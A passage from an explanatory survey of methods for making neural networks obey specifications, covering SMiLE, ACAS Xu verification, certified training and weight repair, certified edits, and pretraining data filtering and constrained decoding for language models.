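But if the backbone's embedding never exceeds 0.6, the original output never exceeds 0.9, so the network already had the property. The correction needlessly lowers its largest output to 0.75. An upper bound of 0.66 on the embedding would have prevented this, because 1.5 × 0.66 is 0.99.

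Francobaldi's thesis found that ordinary training pushes the bounds apart, which gives the backbone more freedom to fit the data. In a test on one artificial task, 15% of the generator's counterexamples were false, meaning that the real network obeyed the rule at those inputs. Penalising the distance between the bounds reduced this to under 2% without harming accuracy. Even when a counterexample is false, the network may still break the rule at another input.

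The same test shows why SMiLE uses an approximate check despite this imprecision. Exact checks of ordinary networks often reached the 300-second limit, even though the largest backbone tested had only about 80 neurons. The approximate check always finished, and its running time did not depend on the size of the backbone.

### Results for trace properties

Francobaldi and Lombardi tested SMiLE on nine artificial functions with linear output limits, on 25 time series where consecutive predictions must not differ too much, and on five datasets where certain pairs of labels must not occur together. The theory does not guarantee that post-training will succeed, but every model ended with no counterexamples.

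The SMiLE paper compares the method with correcting the training labels and with correcting each output at run time. In the worst cases, networks trained on corrected labels broke the rule on more than half of the test inputs. Correcting outputs gave the same guarantee as SMiLE and often slightly better accuracy. But when certain pairs of labels were forbidden, correcting outputs could make each prediction take about 8,000 times as long as with an ordinary network, compared with about twice as long for SMiLE.

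The 8,000-fold slowdown is probably due more to the solver than to output correction itself. The datasets had at most 14 labels, so there were at most 16,384 possible answers, and a program could list the allowed ones in advance.

### Why relational properties needed a penalty

Francobaldi and colleagues extended SMiLE in 2025 to rules that limit how far two outputs may differ when two inputs differ by given amounts. Monotonicity, individual fairness and robustness for all pairs of nearby inputs can take this form. The generator now searches for two inputs and, for each, an embedding within the bounds.

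In preliminary experiments, the original projector failed on these rules by making the network almost constant. With the same bounds of 0.2 and 0.8 and the head 1.5z, a rule might allow the outputs for nearby inputs to differ by at most 0.15. The generator can put one embedding at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, which gives outputs of 0.3 and 1.2. A projector that changes only the head must reduce the head's slope from 1.5 to 0.25, which leaves all the network's outputs between 0.05 and 0.2.

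The bounds have to move closer together as well. If they were 0.1 apart and rose and fell with the backbone, the head could keep a slope of about 1.5. But the projector would then have to solve for the bounds and the head at the same time. The equations multiply unknowns together and need yes-or-no variables for the clip, and solving them exactly proved impractical.

Francobaldi and colleagues therefore replaced exact projection with a penalty on the violation. The penalty's coefficient grows while the violation remains, like the adaptive coefficient in the one-weight model, but it never falls.

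The penalty also has to prevent a trivial fix. Suppose a counterexample uses the embedding 0.8, which is the upper bound. Lowering the bound to 0.79 excludes 0.8, but 0.79 is almost as bad. SMiLE therefore records the counterexample's position as "at the upper bound" rather than as 0.8, so the penalty remains until the violation is gone. This works because the head is linear, so the worst embeddings always lie at the corners of the box.

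The three phases changed too:

- Pretraining now fits the backbone and both bounds to the data, and penalises bounds that cross. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, the clip blocks most of the gradient and training fails.
- The main phase trains on the data and the penalty together. The generator runs again only after training has fixed the last counterexample, and it accepts any counterexample it finds within a time limit.
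- Post-training makes small changes to the bounds and the head, again with a growing penalty, until the generator proves that no counterexample exists. If it cannot, the solver may still provide an upper limit on the worst violation.

The guarantee comes from the generator's final proof, so the penalty doesn't have to be reliable.

### Monotonicity and fairness

The monotonicity test used nine functions of the form x + α sin(ωx), which rise overall but dip along the way. SMiLE followed the curves where they rose and flattened out where they fell. The thesis reports R² scores between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. These functions have one input, and the test did not include other monotone networks, so it can't show whether SMiLE is competitive with sign constraints.

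The guarantee is also slightly weaker than monotonicity. The rule x ≤ x′ includes the case where the two inputs are identical, so the generator can pick two different embeddings for the same input. It then finds a violation unless the head is constant over the whole box. Francobaldi's thesis therefore allows a small tolerance, f(x) ≤ f(x′) + ε, which may be acceptable for machine wear but not for lending.

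For fairness, Francobaldi and colleagues limited how much a prediction about a person, or about a community in the crime-rate dataset, could change when only race changed. SMiLE was more accurate on all three datasets than CertiFair, which penalises unfairness during training. SMiLE's predictions on test data also usually changed by the same amount as CertiFair's or less. Every SMiLE model had a proven limit on this change over the whole input space.

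Some of these limits were loose. For law school admission, the limit on how much the raw score could change ranged from 1 to 5, depending on the model. A limit of 5 allows the score to move from −2.5 to 2.5, which raises the probability of admission from about 8% to 92%. Even a limit of 1 allows a change from 38% to 62%, which reverses the decision.

### Robustness on handwritten digits

In the robustness test, the network detects whether an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shows a 0. It classifies the image as a 0 if its raw score is positive. SMiLE guarantees that changing every pixel by up to δ moves the score by at most ε. Certifying a classification therefore requires only one comparison, between the score's absolute value and ε. If the absolute value is larger, no such change can reverse the classification, so the model certifies it. Otherwise, the model outputs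 a warning.

The table gives results for the first 1,000 test images, with SMiLE's figures averaged over three values of ε. Verified accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and certified.

| δ | Ordinary network under attack | CROWN-IBP, verified | SMiLE, unaltered images | SMiLE, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.80% | 97.57% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 99.2% | 97.87% | 94.33% |
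| 0.10 | 66.8% | 99.0% | 95.87% | 90.57% |

CROWN-IBP, the certified training method described earlier, was more accurate than SMiLE throughout. SMiLE's task is harder because it limits how much the output can change between any two nearby inputs, including images of pure noise, while CROWN-IBP trains for robustness around real images.

SMiLE's verified accuracy of 90.57% is close to that of a model that always answers "not zero". Such a model would be perfectly robust and right about 90% of the time, because only about one image in ten shows a zero. At δ = 0.01, SMiLE is clearly better than this constant model.

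SMiLE's advantage is speed. It classified and certified the 1,000 images in 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.20 seconds for CROWN-IBP. An ordinary network took 0.02 seconds to classify them without certificates. Training SMiLE took 7,717 seconds on average, about half as long as CROWN-IBP but 57 times as long as the ordinary network.

### When generality is worth the price

For the relational properties in these tests, a specialised method is usually better. Sign constraints give exact monotonicity without a solver, leaving out the protected attribute gives exact individual fairness, and CROWN-IBP gives more accurate robust classifiers. SMiLE could still be useful when a robust classifier has to certify answers very quickly.

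General methods such as DeepSaDe and SMiLE are more useful for rules that no architecture was designed to enforce, such as a household budget or a list of forbidden label pairs. The choice between them depends partly on the rule. DeepSaDe can enforce rules that compare outputs with inputs, such as keeping expenses below income, but SMiLE does not yet support these. However, DeepSaDe handles only trace properties and simple feedforward networks, while SMiLE also works with convolutional and recurrent backbones. SMiLE's relational version covers limits on differences between inputs, so it doesn't extend directly to rotation symmetry.

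For a trace property, correcting each output at run time is simpler than either method if the correction is fast.

All the evidence comes from small tasks. The most demanding network in the SMiLE experiments sorted small grey images into two classes, and the embeddings in the relational tests contained only eight numbers. An engineer also can't apply SMiLE to a finished network without adding and training the bounds and the clip. SMiLE requires inputs of a fixed size, and Francobaldi's thesis leaves transformers, which process texts of varying length, to future work.

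## Aircraft collision avoidance: training to a specification or repairing afterwards

When a trained network breaks a safety rule, an engineer can retrain it with the rule in the loss or make the smallest change to the existing weights that fixes the violation. The standard test case for such safety rules is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft.

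### ACAS Xu and its rules

ACAS Xu was first built around a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too big for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks, describes a replacement that uses 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each and needs less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

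Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system selects the one with the lowest score.

Even the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier tests could not rule out faults, so *Reluplex* defines ten properties to prove. One of them requires that the network never answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

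for all inputs: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ s_clear > min(s_weak left, s_strong left, s_weak right, s_strong right)

This is a trace property that covers a whole five-dimensional box of inputs rather than neighborhoods of data points. The verifier proved it for all 42 networks to which it applies.

Of the 36 networks tested, 35 broke another property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. According to *Reluplex*, this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore reveal a fault in either the property or the network.

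### Training until the bounds prove the rule

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, train networks directly on such rules. Their method extends certified training from inputs near an image to all inputs covered by a rule. The loss includes the largest violation that the output bounds allow, so reducing this term to zero proves that the network satisfies the rule.

Loose bounds make this difficult, so ART also splits the region into smaller boxes during training. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object, given its speed v and angle θ:

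report = ReLU(v + 0.5θ) − ReLU(v − θ)

ignore = 0.5 · ReLU(v + 0.5θ) + ReLU(v − θ)

The rule requires "report" to score higher than "ignore" whenever v is between 0 and 5 and θ is between 0.5 and 2.5. Interval arithmetic puts the "report" score at no less than −4.25 and the "ignore" score at no more than 7.625, so its bound on the violation is 11.875. The true maximum is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5. Splitting both ranges in half gives four boxes, and the largest bound among them is 9.125. Training on the tighter bounds wastes less effort on violations that cannot occur. In this example, ART proved that the network satisfies the rule after 11 rounds, with 76 boxes.

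Lin and colleagues used more precise linear bounds, similar to CROWN's, for ACAS Xu. They split up to 200 of the worst boxes at a time, each along the input that seemed to contribute most to the loss.

| Networks | Splitting | Proved to obey their rules | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 that broke a rule | Yes | 100% | 96.10% |
| 36 that broke a rule | No | 94.44% | 94.45% |
| 9 that broke none | Yes | 100% | 96.25% |
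| 9 that broke none | No | 88.89% | 94.29% |

Training took about 69 seconds per network with splitting and 58 seconds without.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the original networks. The original training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues sampled random inputs and used the original networks' answers as labels. For the 36 faulty networks, some of those labels may themselves break the rules, in which case disagreeing with them is an improvement. But agreement was almost the same for the nine networks with no violations, so most of the disagreement probably comes from retraining and from making the network provable. Nearly all of the 36 networks count as faulty because of the rule whose violation turned out to be acceptable.

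ART does not always prove every property. On a second task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide, it proved 481 of 500 local properties, while the original network satisfied 328. Accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%.

### Training, verifying and adding data

A simpler idea, which COMET applies to monotonicity, is to give counterexamples new labels and train on them as well. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, repeat this until a verifier finds no more counterexamples. Suppose the rule is that an input of zero or less must give an output of zero or less, and the network is

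f(x) = −ReLU(2x + 8) + 5 · ReLU(−3x − 7) + 2

The verifier finds that f(−3) = 10. A solver then finds the nearest allowed output, 0, and the program adds the pair (−3, 0) to the data. It also adds nearby points that satisfy the rule, because a single new example has little influence on training.

If the loop that Zavatteri and colleagues use stops, the network is guaranteed to meet its specification, but the loop may never stop. The same is true of the loop that Liu and colleagues use for monotonicity. Zavatteri and colleagues argue that theirs stops with high probability if the network is large enough, and they leave a fuller analysis to future work. They tested it on a robot that must behave politely around people, using networks with at most ten hidden layers of ten neurons.

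Lin and colleagues had little success with a similar approach on ACAS Xu. They trained eight networks on counterexamples from a verifier, or on 5,000 points sampled from the rules' input regions. In most cases neither version enforced the rules, and accuracy sometimes fell sharply. They stopped the counterexample runs after 20 passes through the data because the networks had stopped improving. These results suggest that a list of counterexamples is a weak substitute for bounds over the whole region, although they don't test Zavatteri and colleagues' method, which generates its extra data differently.

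### The smallest change to the weights

Retraining needs data, which the engineer may no longer have, and it can change any of the network's outputs. Weight repair, as in PROF and the last phase of SMiLE, corrects known failures with only a small change.

The most general form of repair uses a solver to find new weights that satisfy the rule for all inputs. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) does this, but its method handles only networks with up to a few hundred weights, and an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The obstacle is the same "exists for all" problem as in robust training.

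Repairing a finite list of inputs in the last layer is much easier. Suppose an input reaches the last layer as the features (1, 2), and the output is 1.3 where the limit is 1. If the two weights change by a and b, the output changes by a + 2b, so the repair must satisfy

a + 2b ≤ −0.3

The smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, is (−0.06, −0.12). It lowers the output by the required 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.3. But it also changes the outputs for other inputs. For example, the output for an input with features (2, 0) falls by 0.12, even if it was correct before.

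The side effect depends on how we measure the size of the change. A linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can minimise the sum of the absolute changes or the largest of them, but not the Euclidean distance.

| What the repair minimises | Change in weights | Effect on features (2, 0) | Effect on features (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | (−0.06, −0.12) | −0.12 | −0.24 |
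| Sum of changes | (0, −0.15) | 0 | −0.30 |
| Largest change | (−0.10, −0.10) | −0.20 | −0.20 |

None of the three is best for both of the other inputs. The smallest change in the weights does not necessarily cause the smallest change in behaviour. An engineer who knows that the answer for (2, 0) is correct can preserve it by adding the constraint 2a = 0.

In earlier layers, a weight affects the output in two ways. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(wx − 1), raising w from 1 to 2 makes its output rise more steeply and makes it switch on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. Because of the second effect, the output no longer changes in proportion to the weight, so a linear programme does not apply.

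*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses two copies of the weights. One copy determines which neurons are on, and the other computes their values. Repair changes only the second copy. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any single layer, so a linear programme finds the smallest change to that layer that fixes every listed input.

The result is no longer an ordinary network, and its output can jump at the switching points. In the example, the neuron still switches on at x = 1, but its value there is now 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so its output jumps from 0 to 1. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor method that keeps the network's original architecture.

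### From listed inputs to whole regions

Repairing a network on a list of inputs does not guarantee correct outputs for the inputs between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur extend their method to whole regions by using the linear pieces that make up a ReLU network. Within one piece, the output at any point is a weighted average of the outputs at the corners. If the allowed outputs form a convex set, as they do for linear limits, correcting the corners corrects the whole piece. The repair does not move the pieces, because it does not change the copy of the weights that determines which neurons are on.

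For example, a digit classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% on clear images to 20% on foggy ones. A line from a clear image to its foggy version contains every intermediate amount of fog. The method can find the network's linear pieces along this line and guarantee the right answer for every image on it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur can compute the pieces quickly only for lines and two-dimensional regions. The ACAS Xu rule about an intruder straight ahead covers a five-dimensional region, so repairing a two-dimensional slice leaves the rest unproved. The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners even before the network divides it into pieces, and a box around a 784-pixel digit image has 2⁷⁸⁴. Chi, Ma and colleagues point out in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that the method of Tao and colleagues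 has the same problem. So does REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), which adds a small correcting network for the linear piece around each failure.

PatchPro, a method by Chi and colleagues, repairs a region of inputs without using the region's corners. It leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small extra network, called a patch, for each region that needs repair. When an input falls in one of these regions, the program adds the patch's output to the original output. Training uses bounds on the combined output and splits regions as ART does, so a loss of zero proves that the region is repaired. Chi and colleagues report proofs for every repaired region on several high-dimensional datasets.

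The regions are small boxes around known inputs. For any other input, PatchPro guesses which patches to apply, and this part has no guarantee.

### Failures fixed and answers broken

Engineers usually hope a repair will also correct similar failures that are not on the list. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with 16 methods on five image classifiers. The study gave each method one set of images for repair and measured the results on another. The table shows averages. "Failures fixed" is the share of misclassified test images that the repaired model classifies correctly, and "answers broken" is the share of all test images that only the original model classified correctly.

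| What the method changes | Failures fixed | Relative change in accuracy | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, by further training | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Selected layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Selected neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

The percentages in the second and last columns are not directly comparable, because a good classifier has few failures to fix. One model misclassified about 14% of its test images. Fixing 14.82% of those would correct about 2% of all images, roughly as many as further training broke on average. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and model fixed more than 5% of the failures without losing accuracy, and ten of these used further training.

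Repair methods that change a network more tend to fix more and break more. One conservative method broke almost nothing but fixed nothing on four of the five models. Results were worse on larger models. The method Apricot fixed over 70% of the failures of a small digit classifier but only 2.6% of those of a medium-sized network, and it lowered the largest model's accuracy by more than 10%.

Repairing a network's accuracy can damage its other properties. REASSURE made the digit classifier about 10% more vulnerable to attacks, in relative terms. 3M-DNN, another method that repairs layers, made a measure of unfairness 44% worse on a dataset of faces. You et al. reduced such side effects by combining the answers of the original and repaired models. However, doing this after a provable repair could undo the repair, because the original model still gives the wrong answers.

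The study has limited relevance to safety rules because it counts wrong labels as faults and did not test ART, PatchPro or the methods of Sotoudeh, Thakur and Tao. But it shows that a repair for listed images may help little with new ones.

### Repairing a transformer

Provable repair of transformers has mostly changed only the final layer, which has few weights when there are few classes. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, repair the layer before it. They tested two language models, BERT and DistilBERT, on judging whether a review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. The failures to be repaired were 47 to 108 texts altered to mislead a classifier.

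WARP treats the effect of a weight change as approximately linear and solves for a small change that corrects the failures. It requires the network to keep its answers on a second list of 200 or 800 texts. It recalculates the approximation and repeats until the real network gives the right answer, with a safety margin, for every listed failure.

WARP fixed all the listed failures and preserved all the answers on the second list. The table shows what happened to other texts.

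| Task and model | Unaltered texts, before | Unaltered texts, after | New attacks, before | New attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 98.2% | 91.4% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| Reviews, BERT | 98.5% | 92.7% | 23.2% | 64.7% |
| Sentence pairs, DistilBERT | 99.2% | 83.8% | 37.4% | 44.1% |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 99.0% | 86.2% | 39.3% | 47.9% |

The repair helped substantially with new attacks on reviews, but on sentence pairs, accuracy under attack stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing. The measured losses on unaltered texts may be larger than they would be in use, because Hsu and colleagues chose texts that the model classified correctly just before the repair, so any change counted as an error. The second list is still essential, because without it accuracy on unaltered texts fell to almost zero.

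Ordinary training of all layers also fixed every listed failure, and anyone can confirm that by running the model on the list. WARP's practical advantage is that it was 8 to 19 points more accurate on new attacks, but it was less accurate on unaltered texts in three of the four cases.

Hsu and colleagues attribute WARP's success partly to the larger layer, which has 768 × 768 weights, while the final layer has 2 × 768. But in the reported runs, WARP restricts each change to two directions in the larger layer. By WARP's formula, this leaves 2 × 768 numbers to choose at each step, as many as the final layer has.

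For each repaired text, WARP also certifies a radius within which the answer cannot change. The radius applies to the repaired layer's numerical inputs, so rewording the text could still change the answer.

### Proving what an edit removes

Engineers can also edit a network to remove a skill, for example by switching off the neurons responsible for it. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove that, after such an edit, one skill is absent for every input in a region and another is still present for every input in its own region.

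They also prove that a finite number of tests cannot establish removal. The reason is that three ReLU neurons can produce a narrow spike:

ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 · ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)

The spike function is zero everywhere except within a distance w of c, where it rises to a peak of w. However many inputs someone tests, a spike can fit between them and preserve the skill there. Uddin and colleagues built a network that passed 40,401 tests on a grid, and a verifier still found an input where the skill survived. Ordinary training produced three similar cases among 160 small networks, with the skill surviving in less than 0.00015% of the input space. The theorem covers fixed testing procedures that use only the network's outputs. Random testing can still give statistical evidence that a skill is rare.

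The largest network in their experiments was a two-layer transformer that represents each token, or unit of text, with 64 numbers. Bounds proved that the edit removed one skill and preserved another when these numbers changed by up to about 0.008. Replacing a single token changes them by at least 2.94, more than 300 times as much, so the proof does not extend to a different text. For a smaller transformer, an exact solver covered every possible sequence of six tokens, plus small changes to the numbers that represent them. In that transformer, the edit reduced the size of the changes under which the preserved skill was proved to work from 0.034 to 0.013.

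Switching off neurons worked better than steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal values. On the small transformer, no strength of steering both removed the unwanted skill and preserved the other.

All these proofs need an exact definition of the skill, such as detecting whether a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful abilities in real language models usually have no such definition.

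## Language models: dangerous knowledge and output format

A company that releases a language model may want it not to know or reveal how to make a biological weapon, and to answer in a fixed format when a program requests data. A method can guarantee the format because it has an exact definition, but methods can only make dangerous information rarer, since there is no exact definition of what counts as dangerous.

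A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, stopping when it picks a special token that marks the end.

A format's rules form a grammar that determines whether a text is valid. "For every prompt x, the output f(x) is valid" is a trace property, and a program can check any single output. With dangerous information, Q would have to pick out every prompt that asks for it, and R would have to rule out every answer that contains it. Nobody can write down either condition, because many facts about viruses help both vaccine researchers and attackers, and the harm an answer does can depend on who is asking. Researchers therefore use a stand-in, such as the score on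 a multiple-choice test. A low score proves nothing about questions outside the test, so every enforcer of this property is heuristic.

The names of the stages also differ for language models. Pretraining is ordinary training on a very large collection of text. "Post-training" usually means further training on smaller, chosen sets of examples, so that the model learns to follow instructions and refuse some requests. It rarely means a small, provable correction to a finished network, like the transformer repairs described earlier.

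### Filtering documents before pretraining

Refusal training changes how a model responds to dangerous questions, but the knowledge often stays in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from acquiring the knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with documents related to biological weapons in the data and some without.

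Their filter has two steps. A program first searches each document for a list of suspicious terms and keeps any document with fewer than two, about 92% of the collection. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to remove. This second step took less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skips the second step and removes every document with two or more of the terms.

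The main test, WMDP-Bio, has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. But always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so a model can beat random guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each option separately and can't compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on it, and their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not measurably fall.

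The main competing method was circuit breaking, a form of post-training that teaches the network to keep its activations unchanged on harmless text but turn them at right angles to their original direction on harmful text, so that later layers can no longer use them.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Better than no safeguard | Better than filtering |
| Options rated separately | At chance | Slightly worse than filtering |
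| Answer supplied in the prompt | No protection | Strong protection |
| Further training on unrelated text | Protection remains | Protection soon disappears |

Filtering also survived further training on relevant text for more than ten times as long as circuit breaking. Durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its weights private can check prompts and answers with a separate classifier, but someone who downloads a model can leave the classifier out. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best overall protection, though no version withstood every test.

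The clearest limit of filtering, shown in the third row, is that it cannot remove information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A model with a search tool could therefore find what its training data lacked. They point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, in which case the model adds little. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this limit by connecting the model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

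Adding false information worked less well than removing true information. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the last phase of pretraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores, possibly because text that resembled biology writing helped the models guess.

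### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the score on harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the part of the score above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on science, code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly. Anthropic does not disclose the size of the model, which it calls "medium".

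The effect looks much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two results are hard to compare. Anthropic's unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge, while the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored about 50% on the biology part of the same benchmark. Some of the remaining 5.8 points may also come from guessing tricks, such as choosing the longest option.

Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful, did best, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples came a close second. Running the large model on the whole collection would have cost too much, so they tried using it only to double-check what the small one flagged. Models trained on the filtered documents had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained without any filter. Real web documents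 probably differ too much from the artificial ones for the first comparison to be reliable.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards the harmless text in them and misses dangerous sentences in documents that are otherwise harmless. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to reveal much about weapons knowledge, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. Neither version of their filter trains the model to predict medical tokens. One still lets the model read them, while the other replaces each with a placeholder.

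Filtering tokens and filtering documents could make models with 521 million weights equally bad at predicting medical text, but filtering tokens did less damage to their predictions of biology text. The advantage grew with model size. The largest model trained with placeholders was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

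These figures measure prediction error, which token filtering targets directly, so Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models questions to answer. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores on other subjects did not fall. On open questions about health, the models trained with token filtering scored at least ten times lower for correctness, and one began an answer with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

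Rathi and Radford tested the common worry that a model must know about a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary ones. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

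Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy after token filtering because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In line with this, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology texts from infectious disease texts. Developers may therefore have difficulty getting a model to discuss one filtered subject and refuse another.

### Collecting the knowledge in chosen weights

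Every filter depends on its labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of dangerous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. A less strict classifier would discard fewer harmless documents but miss more of the dangerous ones.

Their method, SGTM, lets the model learn from the dangerous text and then deletes what it learned. It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the training data into three groups:

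- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The method combines an architectural choice, a change to training and an edit to the finished model. Because the developer chooses the weights in advance, they don't have to search a trained network for the neurons that hold a skill.

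SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights hold some of the unwanted knowledge, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change them more than it changes the other weights. Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still reaches the other weights by training a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then deleting the reserved weights to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter with the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. Less Spanish remained as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

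A second test removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. It compared SGTM with two data filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same level of general knowledge, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Its resistance to further training was similar to that of the filtered models and far better than that of a standard post-training method for removing knowledge.

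SGTM also gives the developer two models from one training run, because the version before deletion still has the knowledge and could serve trusted users. The evidence is limited because the models were tiny and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. The researchers also expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable when the prompt supplies the missing information.

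### Willingness to help, and when to teach refusal

A model can lack dangerous knowledge and still try to help with a harmful request. Filtering training data seems to reduce this willingness less effectively than it removes knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to mislead than models that had seen it. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model doesn't need such facts to produce abuse or agree to a harmful request.

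In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filter the training data and also add safety data. They rewrite harmful web pages to explain the danger, add examples of refusals with reasons, and mark harmful text with a special token. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on standard tests fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to add this safety data to pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Some models received the safety data from the start. The others started with safe text alone and received the safety data after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

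With ordinary text generation, the models that started receiving the safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the least likely to comply with harmful requests. Before any post-training, the model that never received the data was the most likely to comply. After harmless further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting immediately worked best with a different generation method, which produces several continuations at once and drops those in which the special token for harmful text looks likely to come next. A model that has seen this token throughout training probably links it more reliably to harmful text.

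Average scores on general tests stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%, so timing had little effect on other abilities. An earlier start also means more safety data in total, which weakens the comparison. Sam and colleagues reply that quantity alone cannot explain the results, because the models with the most safety data were not always the safest.

They treat the model that never received safety data as equivalent to filtering in the style of *Deep Ignorance*, which overstates the similarity. O'Brien and colleagues removed one scientific subject and measured knowledge of it, while Sam and colleagues removed harmful text of every kind and measured compliance. A model could comply with harmful requests and still know nothing about biological weapons.

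### Guaranteeing a format by masking tokens

The most common way to enforce an output format is constrained decoding, also called token masking. Before the model generates each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest to add up to 1. If a number must come next, for example, only tokens that begin or continue a number remain. Like a projection layer, the program needs only the current prompt and output, but it has to act before the output is complete.

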